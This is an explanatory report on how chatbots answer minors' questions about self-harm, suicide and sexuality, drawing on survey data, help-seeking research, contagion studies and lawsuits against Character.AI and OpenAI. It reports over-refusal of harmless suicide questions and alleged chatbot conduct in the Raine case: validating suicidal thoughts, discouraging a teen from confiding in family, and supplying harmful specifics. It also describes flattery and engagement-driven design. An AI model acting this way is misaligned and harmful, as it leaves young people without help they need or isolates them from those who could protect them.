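# Answering minors' questions about mental health, self-harm and sexuality

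## The questions and the possible replies

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many teenagers have asked chatbots about subjects that are hard to raise with a parent, a teacher or a doctor, including low mood, self-harm, suicide, sex, and sexual or gender identity. The companies that run these chatbots have to decide how they should respond when the person asking is, or may be, under 18. A chatbot can inform, which means answering the question with content and detail fitted to the asker's age and risk. Or it can deflect, which means leaving the question unanswered and offering something else, such as a helpline number or advice to ask an adult. Since 2024, families have also been asking courts to judge the companies' choices.

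Two kinds of chatbot are relevant here. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, helps with any task, from homework to recipes. A companion chatbot, such as Character.AI or Replika, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review written at the American text-message helpline Crisis Text Line. They point out that companies build companions for engagement and emotional connection, but that a good response to a crisis may require setting a limit. Apps made expressly for therapy are a separate category, with clinical aims and their own regulatory questions.

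### One message, five replies

A 15-year-old writes to a chatbot that hurting herself makes her feel better, and asks if that is normal.

She is describing self-harm, which means deliberately hurting oneself, with or without a wish to die. Some, but not all, young people who self-harm also have suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, which range from passing thoughts to a plan. There is no way to tell from her one sentence whether she has such thoughts, whether she has an injury that needs attention now, or whether anyone else knows.

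Her question is harder than it looks, because "normal" can mean common, or healthy, or it can stand in for "is there something wrong with me?" A bare yes could sound like approval. A bare no could confirm the shame that kept her from asking a person. Here are five things a system might do:

- Refuse. It states that it cannot discuss self-harm and invites her to ask about something else.
- Give only a helpline. It expresses concern and supplies a crisis number, and her question stays where it was.
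- Give a general answer. It explains that some people who hurt themselves feel relief for a short time, and that self-harm is usually a sign of distress. This is roughly what a health leaflet would tell her.
- Give a full answer with a referral. It tells her that others have felt that relief too, that it fades and leaves the cause of the distress in place, and that people do get better with help. It then helps her think of an adult she could safely tell, and adds the helpline.
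- Ask a question back. It asks whether she is safe at the moment, or whether she has had thoughts of ending her life, before it goes any further.

Refusing is the bluntest way to deflect, and giving only a helpline is a gentler one. The two answers in the middle of the list both inform, though to different degrees. Asking a question back could do either, depending on what follows. Replies therefore range from informing to deflecting, according to how much of her question they answer. What else a reply includes is a separate choice. A referral to a person or service can accompany an answer or replace one.

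Zuromski and colleagues report that many studies treat the offer of a crisis resource as a main indicator of a chatbot's safety. On that measure, the second and fourth replies would score alike because both include the same crisis number. The reviewers also see agreement emerging on some elements of a good response to a young person who discloses suicidal thoughts: empathy, validation, and resources or referrals. A warm reply could include all of these and still leave out what the 15-year-old wanted to know.

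Asking a question back is the reply closest to how a clinician would begin, since recommended practice is to first find out how severe and immediate the risk is. But a clinician who gets a worrying answer can keep the patient in the room and phone someone, while a chatbot can usually offer only words and links. A teenager who asks one question and gets three back may also close the window.

### Kinds of question

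The 15-year-old's message is one of many kinds that minors send, and the risks differ a good deal between them, so a rule that suits one kind can be absurd for another.

The simplest questions are requests for facts about a condition: what depression is, how it differs from ordinary sadness, whether a panic attack is dangerous, what happens at a first appointment with a psychologist. Textbooks and public health sites publish the answers, but chatbots have refused to give them. Zuromski and colleagues cite experiments by Röttger and colleagues in which many chatbots refused harmless questions that mentioned suicide. The experimenters called this fault "exaggerated safety". It is also called over-refusal, which means refusing a question that the system could have answered safely.

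A minor who asks "Am I normal?" wants to know both whether other people have the same experience and whether it is a problem. A boy might ask if other people cry for no reason, or a girl might ask whether she should have started her periods by now. Often the facts are reassuring and the answer can be short. A good answer about self-harm has to say that other people do it too and also that it deserves help, because the first point alone could make it seem harmless.

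Some young people ask how to help a friend. For example, a classmate has told a student that she is hurting herself and made the student promise not to tell anyone. The student wants to know what to say to her and whether to break the promise. The classmate's safety may depend on the reply, and the student may be the only person who knows. Sometimes young people who ask about a friend are asking about themselves.

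A young person may disclose risk without asking a question. She may say that she is self-harming, that she has thought about suicide, or that somebody at home is hurting her. An appropriate reply depends on the system recognising the disclosure, which may not be evident from any single message. Zuromski and colleagues describe indirect wording, ambiguity and disclosure spread over many messages as typical of adolescents, and chatbots do worst in tests under these conditions.

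Requests for dangerous detail are those whose answers could help someone come to harm, for example by making self-harm or suicide easier to carry out or hide. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes research which found that most chatbots now withhold harmful specifics about suicide and self-harm but supply them far more readily about eating disorders and drug use. Few dispute that a system should withhold this detail from a minor. What it should offer instead is an open question, since a young person who asks for such detail may be the one who most needs the conversation to go on.

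Sexual health covers puberty, contraception, infections and consent. People disagree about what is suitable at each age, how explicit an answer should be, and how much say parents should have. They worry much less about imitation, the fear that dominates the debate on suicide. Ignorance also carries physical risks, including unplanned pregnancy and untreated infection.

Questions about orientation or identity usually involve no dangerous information to withhold. A 14-year-old girl may ask if a crush on another girl means she is gay, or a boy may ask how to tell his parents he is gay. The risk may come from the referral, because advice to talk to a parent is sound for some teenagers but puts others at risk at home. Zuromski and colleagues raise a similar concern about suicide risk, since nobody has established whether chatbots can identify the cases in which involving a parent would itself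 endanger the child.

The kinds of question overlap. The 15-year-old's message is an "am I normal?" question and a disclosure of risk in one sentence. A system will give her the leaflet if it misses the disclosure, or the telephone number if it misses the question. A filter that reacts only to the topic might mistake the message for a request for dangerous detail.

### Two deaths before the courts

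Two lawsuits made these choices a public matter. One concerns a companion chatbot and the other a general-purpose one.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that year after months of conversation with a chatbot on the company's platform, Character.AI, where people talk to characters created mostly by other users. She claimed that his long and intimate exchanges with the chatbots led to his death, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Her lawyers stressed that the platform had few if any means of protecting him or alerting an adult, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit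 with Florida Mother* (2026), and she objected that the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and even a psychotherapist.

Character.AI relied in part on a free-speech defence, which courts had reportedly rejected before the parties settled, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. A filing of 7 January 2026 shows an agreement covering all the defendants, who also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The federal court in Florida then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement left no verdict on what caused the boy's death. In *An Update on Character.ai*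 (2026), dated 12 October, the company announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, and that it would wind the platform down if no workable bid came. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the suit alleges that the model then behind ChatGPT made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful specifics. The claims are for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a manufacturer liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness.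 According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents also object that OpenAI was technically able to block such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

OpenAI called the death "tragic" in its court filing and denied responsibility. On the day the Raines sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It has since strengthened ChatGPT's handling of suicide and self-harm and issued rules for teenage users. It argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take the case outside product liability law.

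The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raines' case with eleven others in February 2026 so that they could be handled together. OpenAI had supported this and Matthew Raine had opposed it. By July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more suits, and the litigation could run for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

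The Raines' point about blocking gives some support to the view that chatbots should refuse to talk to minors about suicide, but both families also complain that something was missing. Garcia's lawyers faulted the lack of any alert to an adult, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT steered their son away from the people who could have helped him. Both cases also concern more than a single answer. The lawyers who asked for the California suits to be joined listed design features common to the first eight, including the Raines': a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, constant encouragement to keep messaging, and availability at every hour. By their account, these features can make a general-purpose chatbot work much like a companion. A ruling on them would matter a great deal to OpenAI, but it might give little guidance on how to reply to a 15-year-old who has just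 asked her first question.

### Two opposed worries

An answer might do harm by supplying a dangerous detail, making self-harm seem ordinary, or giving someone an idea they did not already have. A helpful answer can also do harm. A teenager who finds the chatbot kind and useful may feel that she has had the help she needed and put off telling a person while her condition gets worse. Zuromski and colleagues take this delay seriously, although they note that comparable research on young people does not yet exist.

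Refusing to answer may also do harm. A girl who has found the courage to ask may conclude from a refusal that what she does is too shameful to discuss. She may then ask a worse source, or nobody. Offering a helpline number does not necessarily prevent this. The reviewers cite a set of interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling the crisis line that the chatbot had suggested, and some had found the suggestion itself distressing. The interviews did not include minors and cannot show how common this reaction is, but they are a reason to doubt that deflecting is automatically the cautious choice.

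No outcome data from young chatbot users yet directly support either worry. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed such users over time to see whether the conversations changed their risk of suicide or their likelihood of seeking treatment. Most of the available evidence comes from newsrooms, clinics and classrooms, older settings where adults had to decide what to tell young people.

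## Why young people ask a chatbot

### How many ask, and about what

About one in five young Americans has asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, using a panel that the research institute RAND maintains to represent the country. After weighting, 19.2% said they had ever sought such advice from a chatbot when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8 million people.

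Some of those users were adults. In the unweighted data, 23 of 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 (10%) and 83 of 448 aged 15 to 17 (19%) had asked a chatbot. Across all ages, the odds of having asked were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men.

Of the young people who had asked a chatbot, 63.3% had told nobody about it, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These percentages are rough because they describe only about 190 people. They also cover only whether young people mentioned the chatbot, so some who told nobody about it may still have talked to someone about being unhappy.

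An earlier survey by the same research group, in February and March 2025, found a lower share, 13.1% (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). A slight change in the question and a different mix of panels may explain part of the rise. The share of users who asked at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, but because there were more users overall, these regular users made up about one in twelve young people in both surveys. The growth was among those who asked less than monthly.

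In the later survey, McBain and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White young people in whether they had ever asked a chatbot about their mental health. Among those who had, the odds of asking at least monthly were five times as high for Black users as for White ones. That estimate is based on only 16 Black users, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 20.7, so the true difference could be small or very large. Zuromski and colleagues misreport the result, writing that Black young people are five times as likely as White ones to turn to a chatbot about their mental health.

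Shares in other surveys range from 12% to about a third, largely because the researchers asked about different things. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* covers nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children, some as young as 9. The research organisation NORC polled 1,017 American teenagers for its *Spotlight on Health* (2026).

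| Survey | Ages | What the researchers asked about | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17 | Ever getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 12–21 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| NORC | 13–17 | Using AI in the past three months for "another health topic", such as sleep, mental health, stress or relationships | 21% |
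| Youth Endowment Fund | 13–17 | Using a chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users, or about 32% of all |

The last figure is the highest, probably because it covers personal problems such as a quarrel with a friend, and few teenagers would call a chat about that mental health support.

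Logs of real conversations give much smaller numbers than the surveys. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which were not limited to teenagers. A real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem in 0.21% of them, and 4.90% touched on mental health at all. These numbers are compatible with the surveys, because a teenager who asks about homework a hundred times and about panic attacks once would count in a survey as having asked a chatbot about mental health, even though only about 1% of her conversations were about it.

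Questions about the body are more common than questions about feelings. In Common Sense Media's survey, 57% of young AI users had sought information or advice about their health or body. The share rose with age, from 42% of those aged 9 to 12 to 75% of those aged 16 and 17. The survey counted the summaries that appear above search results as AI. *Nearly 6 in 10 Teens Say Social Media Influenced a Health-Related Decision* (Avripas, Comperchio and colleagues, 2026) reports from the NORC poll that 44% of teenagers had used AI for health information in the previous three months, most often about exercise (33%) or diet (28%). The poll put mental health into a catch-all item, which 8% of the teenagers skipped, compared with 2% for each of the other topics. They may have skipped it because the wording was vague, or because they did not want to say.

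None of these surveys reports separately on self-harm, suicide, contraception or sexual identity, so there is no good estimate of how many minors ask the questions that worry adults most. Many have a reason to ask. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 14% of teenagers reported self-harm within the past year and 12% reported suicidal thoughts.

Most young people would turn to a person before a chatbot. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For questions about health or the body, 12% chose a chatbot. Children who often feel lonely may have the fewest people to tell, and 14% of them would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely.

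### From noticing a problem to getting help

Help-seeking means looking for information, support or treatment for a problem. *Perceived barriers and facilitators to mental health help-seeking in young people* (Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen, 2010) describes a model in which a young person notices a problem, tells someone she needs help, works out who could provide it, and is willing to go to that person and open up. Many young people don't complete these steps. In studies the review cites, all done long before ChatGPT, between 18% and 34% of young people with high levels of depression or anxiety had sought professional help.

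The reviewers collected 22 studies in which young people gave their reasons for not seeking help. They counted how often each reason came up in 13 of these studies, which relied mostly on interviews and focus groups.

Some young people don't seek help because they cannot tell whether their problem is serious. Difficulty in recognising symptoms came up in 5 of the 13 studies. In one, distressed young people knew they felt bad but kept stretching their idea of "normal" to include worse distress, which let them avoid seeking help. Someone in that position might reasonably ask "Am I normal?", but the question is awkward to put to a doctor because making an appointment already implies that something is wrong.

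Others know something is wrong but tell nobody. Stigma came up in 10 of the 13 studies, more than any other barrier. In a 1990 survey by Dubow, 53% of young people said their problem was too personal to tell anyone, and 55% felt no person or service could help. Many also wanted to cope alone. In Sheffield's 2004 survey of Australian students aged 15 to 17, 45% gave this as a reason for not seeing a school counsellor.

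Some young people also avoid asking adults for help because they fear the adult will tell someone else. Concerns about confidentiality and trust appeared in 6 of the 13 studies. Zuromski and colleagues add that suicidal young people may fear that someone will tell their parents or that they will end up in hospital. *What are the barriers, facilitators and interventions targeting help-seeking behaviours*, a review of 54 studies, reports that Canadian students aged 11 to 15 feared coercion and that students at rural Australian high schools were concerned about gossip. The concern about gossip is reasonable in a town where the counsellor may know the family.

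Young people also face practical difficulties. Half of the students in Sheffield's survey said a psychologist was too expensive, and 28% did not know where to find one. A minor usually needs a parent to solve both problems, but parents face barriers of their own, so telling a parent may not be enough to get help. *Why do children and adolescents (not) seek and access professional help* (Radez, Reardon and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which parents named costs, waiting times, trouble recognising the problem and not knowing where to go.

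A chatbot makes several of these steps easier at once. It costs little or nothing, it is available at night, and a teenager can type a half-formed question without watching anyone's face or first deciding that she has a problem. McBain and colleagues attribute the high rates of use to low cost, immediacy and "perceived privacy". Chats may be less private than they seem, though 71% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey knew that a chatbot might use what they typed to train or improve the AI. They may worry more about their parents finding out than about a company storing what they type.

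For some young people, telling a parent or teacher about a problem is itself a risk. A boy who has not told his family that he is gay may be unable to explain why he is unhappy without coming out. If he expects his parents to be hostile, he has good reason to look for information where nobody knows him. A girl whose stepfather hits her may fear that telling a teacher will start an investigation she cannot stop, or that her stepfather will find out she told. Both can learn something online before they decide whom to tell.

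The surveys offer only indirect evidence on these groups. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of those with no experience of such violence. Its figures do not separate violence at home from violence elsewhere. McBain and colleagues did not report results by sexual orientation or gender identity. They also required consent from an adult in the household before a minor could take part, and the Pew and NORC researchers recruited teenagers through their parents. Teenagers who are hiding something from their parents might be missing from such samples, or might answer guardedly.

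Some young people ask chatbots about their mental health even though they can reach professional help. In the November 2025 survey, 27.7% of respondents who had recently talked to a clinician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. People who are more distressed probably do more of both. Still, of the 184 chatbot users in the researchers' statistical models, 130 had not spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the previous six months. Some will not have needed to, but others may have been going without help they needed. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental condition were receiving no professional help.

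### Whether online help works

Young people generally find the advice helpful. In the November 2025 survey, 25.0% of users called it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that these ratings may partly reflect flattery, since chatbots tend to agree with users. A young person quoted in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) described this tendency: "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear."

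Randomized trials give a better test than ratings, because they compare similar people with and without a chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found 31 such trials, with 29,637 participants, and pooled the results of 26. The chatbots were built to relieve distress or encourage healthy behaviour. People who used one ended up 0.35 standard deviations less distressed than people who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.46). If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up better off than about 64% of the comparison group. The effect was a little larger for depression, at 0.43, and much smaller for healthy behaviour, at 0.11. The chatbots had little effect on self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can manage things herself.

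This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a 14-year-old using ChatGPT. The reviewers searched for trials on people aged 15 to 39, so the review includes few younger teenagers. Some trials compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. The most consistent results came from retrieval-based chatbots, which select their replies from a stored set. The reviewers, whose search ended in January 2025, judged the overall effect inconclusive for generative chatbots, which compose new text as ChatGPT does.

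Young people who seek support from chatbots mostly use general-purpose ones, the less tested kind. Surgo Health found that 69% do, according to MindSite News. Surgo, a company that works on access to healthcare, and two nonprofits surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, according to Education Week (2026).

Chatbots can also be compared with text-message crisis lines staffed by people. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for one, report that such services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful, but that there is not enough evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That evidence is also lacking for most psychological and social treatments for suicidal young people, though dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured talking treatment, has reduced suicidal thoughts. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss chatbots merely because nobody has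 shown that they prevent suicide, but there should at least be evidence that they relieve distress in the age group that uses them.

### Whether comfort delays human help

Suppose the 15-year-old who asked whether self-harm was normal gets a kind and accurate reply. She decides she has dealt with the matter and does not tell her aunt, though she had half planned to. Over the next three months the self-harm gets worse. Zuromski and colleagues think adolescents may be especially prone to this kind of delay because they strongly want connection and approval.

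Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter told Common Sense Media that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, younger adults were more likely than older ones to take health advice from AI without seeing a doctor afterwards. But the poll does not show that anyone missed care they needed. A 20-year-old who learns that her rash is harmless, for example, has no reason to see a doctor.

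The high rate of secrecy is weaker evidence that chatbots replace other help than it seems, because young people who hide their chatbot use may still have told someone about their distress. Chatbot users had also seen more clinicians, while one might expect them to have seen fewer if chatbots commonly replaced professionals. A survey taken at one moment cannot rule out replacement, since the most distressed young people might have sought help even sooner without a chatbot.

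The effect of asking a chatbot depends largely on what the young person would otherwise have done. If the 15-year-old was about to tell her aunt, a comforting chatbot could delay that conversation by three months. If she was going to tell nobody, there was no human help to delay, and the reply may be the only accurate information she gets. The second case is probably common, since most distressed young people did not seek professional help even before these chatbots existed. But friends and family also provide help, and no survey shows how many conversations with them a chatbot has replaced.

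Talking to a chatbot might lead a young person to seek human help sooner. Gulliver and colleagues report that in the few interview studies that asked what made seeking help easier, young people mentioned good past experiences of it and encouragement from others. A good first exchange with a chatbot might serve as such an experience, particularly if the reply helps the young person work out what to say to an adult. Some support for this comes from suicide-prevention programmes that don't use chatbots. Zuromski and colleagues describe programmes that identify what is stopping a person from seeking help and address it directly, with promising results. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do the same.

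Many chatbots may not currently direct children to help. Of the children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who felt lonely at least some of the time. Many of the others will have been talking about everyday problems, such as homework or a sibling, and not all of them needed this information, but the figures leave room for many missed opportunities.

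The worry about delay applies more to some uses than others. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, report that the link between AI use and poor mental health is strongest when people use AI to meet social or emotional needs. Use for learning or finding information generally shows no such link. Most of this research measured people at a single point in time, so it cannot establish causation. One study followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is somewhat reassuring, although the study measured symptoms and not whether the adolescents sought help. Nightly conversations with a chatbot that always agrees could plausibly keep someone from seeing a doctor, but a short factual answer about panic attacks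 probably would not.

Researchers still need to measure what young people do after talking to a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues propose following adolescents at high risk, for example after a hospital stay, and surveying them briefly several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts, and whether they have turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. With the participants' permission, researchers could match the answers to the text of their chats. They could then see whether teenagers who confide in a chatbot are more or less likely to tell a person within the next few days, and which kinds of reply affect this.

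## Can information about suicide and self-harm cause it?

When researchers have asked teenagers direct questions about suicide, they have found no resulting rise in suicidal or self-harming behaviour. Many adults avoid the subject because they fear putting the idea into teenagers' heads, and the fear has some basis. Suicides tend to rise after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and some young people who self-harm say that posts they saw online made it worse. Researchers use the word "contagion" for a rise in suicidal or self-harming behaviour that results from exposure to other people's.

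### How contagion might work

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways that media reports might lead to suicide. A reader may identify with the person who died, especially if that person was famous or admired. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a normal or acceptable way to deal with problems. A report that describes a method may bring that method to mind for someone already considering suicide.

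What a chatbot can safely tell a teenager depends on how contagion mainly works. If it works through identification, a factual answer without a story should carry little risk. If it works through learning a method, leaving out the method should remove most of the danger. Normalisation would be harder to avoid when answering the 15-year-old who asks whether self-harm is normal.

The role of identification has some experimental support. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015) describes a laboratory study in which people who were more vulnerable to suicide became more suicidal after watching a film that ended in a suicide, particularly if they identified with the character who died. The rise appeared in this group even though less vulnerable viewers had stronger emotional reactions to the film.

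### News coverage

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose young hero dies by suicide, reportedly set off a wave of similar deaths among young men. Researchers now call the spread of suicide through the media the Werther effect.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found 31 studies that compared the number of suicides in a population before and after news coverage of suicide, and drew their main results from the 20 with the lower risk of bias. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over about four weeks. When the reports gave the method, suicides by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

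Most of the studies did not report the base rate needed to convert these percentages into numbers of deaths. For the United States, monthly counts are available in Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*. Between 2013 and early 2017, about 2,960 Americans aged 10 to 64 died by suicide in an average month, or 12.7 per million. A 13% rise would mean about 385 more deaths in a month, or 1.7 per million. Among those aged 10 to 17, the average was 116 deaths a month, so the same rise would mean about 15 more, or one for every 2.2 million people of that age. The true number for teenagers could be higher, since the 13% figure is for whole populations and young people may be more susceptible. The risk to any one reader is very small, but coverage that reaches a whole country can still contribute to many deaths.

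The 13% figure is uncertain in other ways. Before-and-after comparisons cannot prove that the coverage caused the deaths, and the pattern of results suggests that some studies finding no effect were never published. When the reviewers added the weaker studies, the rise fell to 10%. The rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, which fits the idea that people identify most with the celebrities they know best.

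The result for methods could mean that reports lead more people to attempt suicide, or that they change the method used by people who would have attempted it anyway. Total suicides also rose, so switching methods probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

General reporting, which includes news about people who are not famous and broader discussion of suicide, showed almost no effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, with a confidence interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that any mention of suicide is dangerous. But the estimate comes from only five studies, which mostly counted deaths over the next day or week, and it combines reports that may do harm with reports that may help. The reviewers therefore still support guidelines that ask journalists to leave out methods and avoid glorifying the death.

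### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a high-school girl who dies by suicide. Clinicians had warned that it might lead viewers to imitate her. Bridge and colleagues used national death records to check whether it had.

In April, the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 29% higher than expected from the earlier trend and the time of year (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). The researchers estimated 195 additional deaths in this age group between April and December, or roughly six per million, with about 58 of those deaths in April. They found no significant rise among adults. They also found no change in homicides, which they had included to check whether something else had affected death rates that spring.

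Bridge et al. had expected girls to be most affected, but the rise was statistically significant only in boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that this made the series an unlikely cause. He also noted that suicides among boys had risen just as much in March, before the release. Suicide among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which he thought was too much for one television series to explain. Because the forecasting model predicted a nearly flat rate for 2017, its estimate of the series' effect would have included a rise that had other causes.

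In *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that boys could also identify with the main character's distress, and that boys account for most suicide deaths at this age. They had already noted that a trailer released on 1 March might explain the early rise. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that contagion researchers would not expect advertising for a programme to have as large an effect as the programme itself.

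Later studies had conflicting results. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of research on the series, includes a 2022 analysis by Romer that found no effect on youth suicides after adjusting for seasonal changes and longer trends. It also includes an Ontario study that found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, an increase of 18%. The increase was similar in males and females. One might expect the method shown in the series to have become more common if viewers had copied it, but it did not.

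None of these death records show who had watched the series. Romer's objections are too strong for the 195 deaths to count as an established toll, but he still thought the series had probably done vulnerable girls more harm than good. He found a small rise in suicides among girls in April, with no matching rise in March. It was not statistically significant, but he considered it a more believable sign of contagion than the rise among boys.

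### Self-harm images and posts

Research on online self-harm content relies more on what young people say about their reactions. Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, reviewed 19 studies of children and young people. Some participants said that images had given them ideas for new methods, made self-harm seem normal or made their own self-harm worse. Others said the images made them feel less alone or helped them find support, and in two studies some used the images as a substitute for hurting themselves.

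Reactions from other users may also encourage self-harm. One of the reviewed studies covered 1,152 people who had posted pictures on Instagram. Pictures of more severe injuries drew more comments, most of them neutral or sympathetic. Such sympathy could reward more severe injuries without anyone intending it. Evidence of effects on behaviour was weaker. In Ontario, a teenager's video drew wide publicity after her death, but researchers found no resulting increase in emergency visits for suicidal behaviour among people aged 11 to 17.

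Survey evidence is more worrying. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 5,000 social media users, 83% of whom had seen self-harm content they had not searched for. About three-quarters of those with a history of self-harm said such content had led them to hurt themselves more severely. But about 95% of respondents had such a history, so they were far from typical of young people in general.

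The national survey *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* found a much lower figure. About 17% of respondents who had self-harmed said they had done so because of content they had seen, and the odds were four times as high for young people as for adults. People can be wrong about why they did something, so neither figure measures how much self-harm the content caused. Still, 63% of the Australians who had seen such content said it worsened their mood and only 3% said it improved it, so it would be unwise to assume that most of it is harmless.

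Images may be more likely than text to prompt self-harm. Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017), in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, interviewed 21 people aged 16 to 24 who had self-harmed. Participants said they used the internet in connection with self-harm mainly for images rather than written exchanges, and they described physical reactions to the images and a wish to act on them. A chatbot's written explanation of why people self-harm contains no such images, but interviews with 21 people cannot show that text is safe.

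### Asking about suicide

It is easier to test whether asking about suicide plants the idea than to test the effects of news or social media, because researchers can randomly choose who gets asked. In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, Gould and colleagues (2005) studied 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm that comes from a medical procedure.) They randomly assigned whole classes to one of two surveys. One asked about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and the other left those questions out. Two days later, both groups took a second survey that measured distress and suicidal ideation.

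In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had answered the suicide questions reported suicidal ideation, compared with 3.9% of the others. Chance could easily produce this gap. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true difference between a decrease of 0.8 percentage points and an increase of 2.4, so the trial rules out a large harmful effect but not a small one. Distress was also similar in the two groups, both straight after the first survey and two days later.

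Students already at risk did no worse when they were asked about suicide. According to PsychiatryOnline, 18.9% of depressed students who had seen the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who had not. Gould suggested that the questions may have relieved students who were afraid to raise the subject themselves.

Other studies have mostly had similar results. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) pooled research from 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking about suicide. *What's the harm in asking?*, a review from the CHEO Research Institute in Canada, compared people who had been asked with people who had not, and found the same for suicidal behaviour, self-harm and distress. The reviewers wanted more trials with a low risk of bias before considering the question settled.

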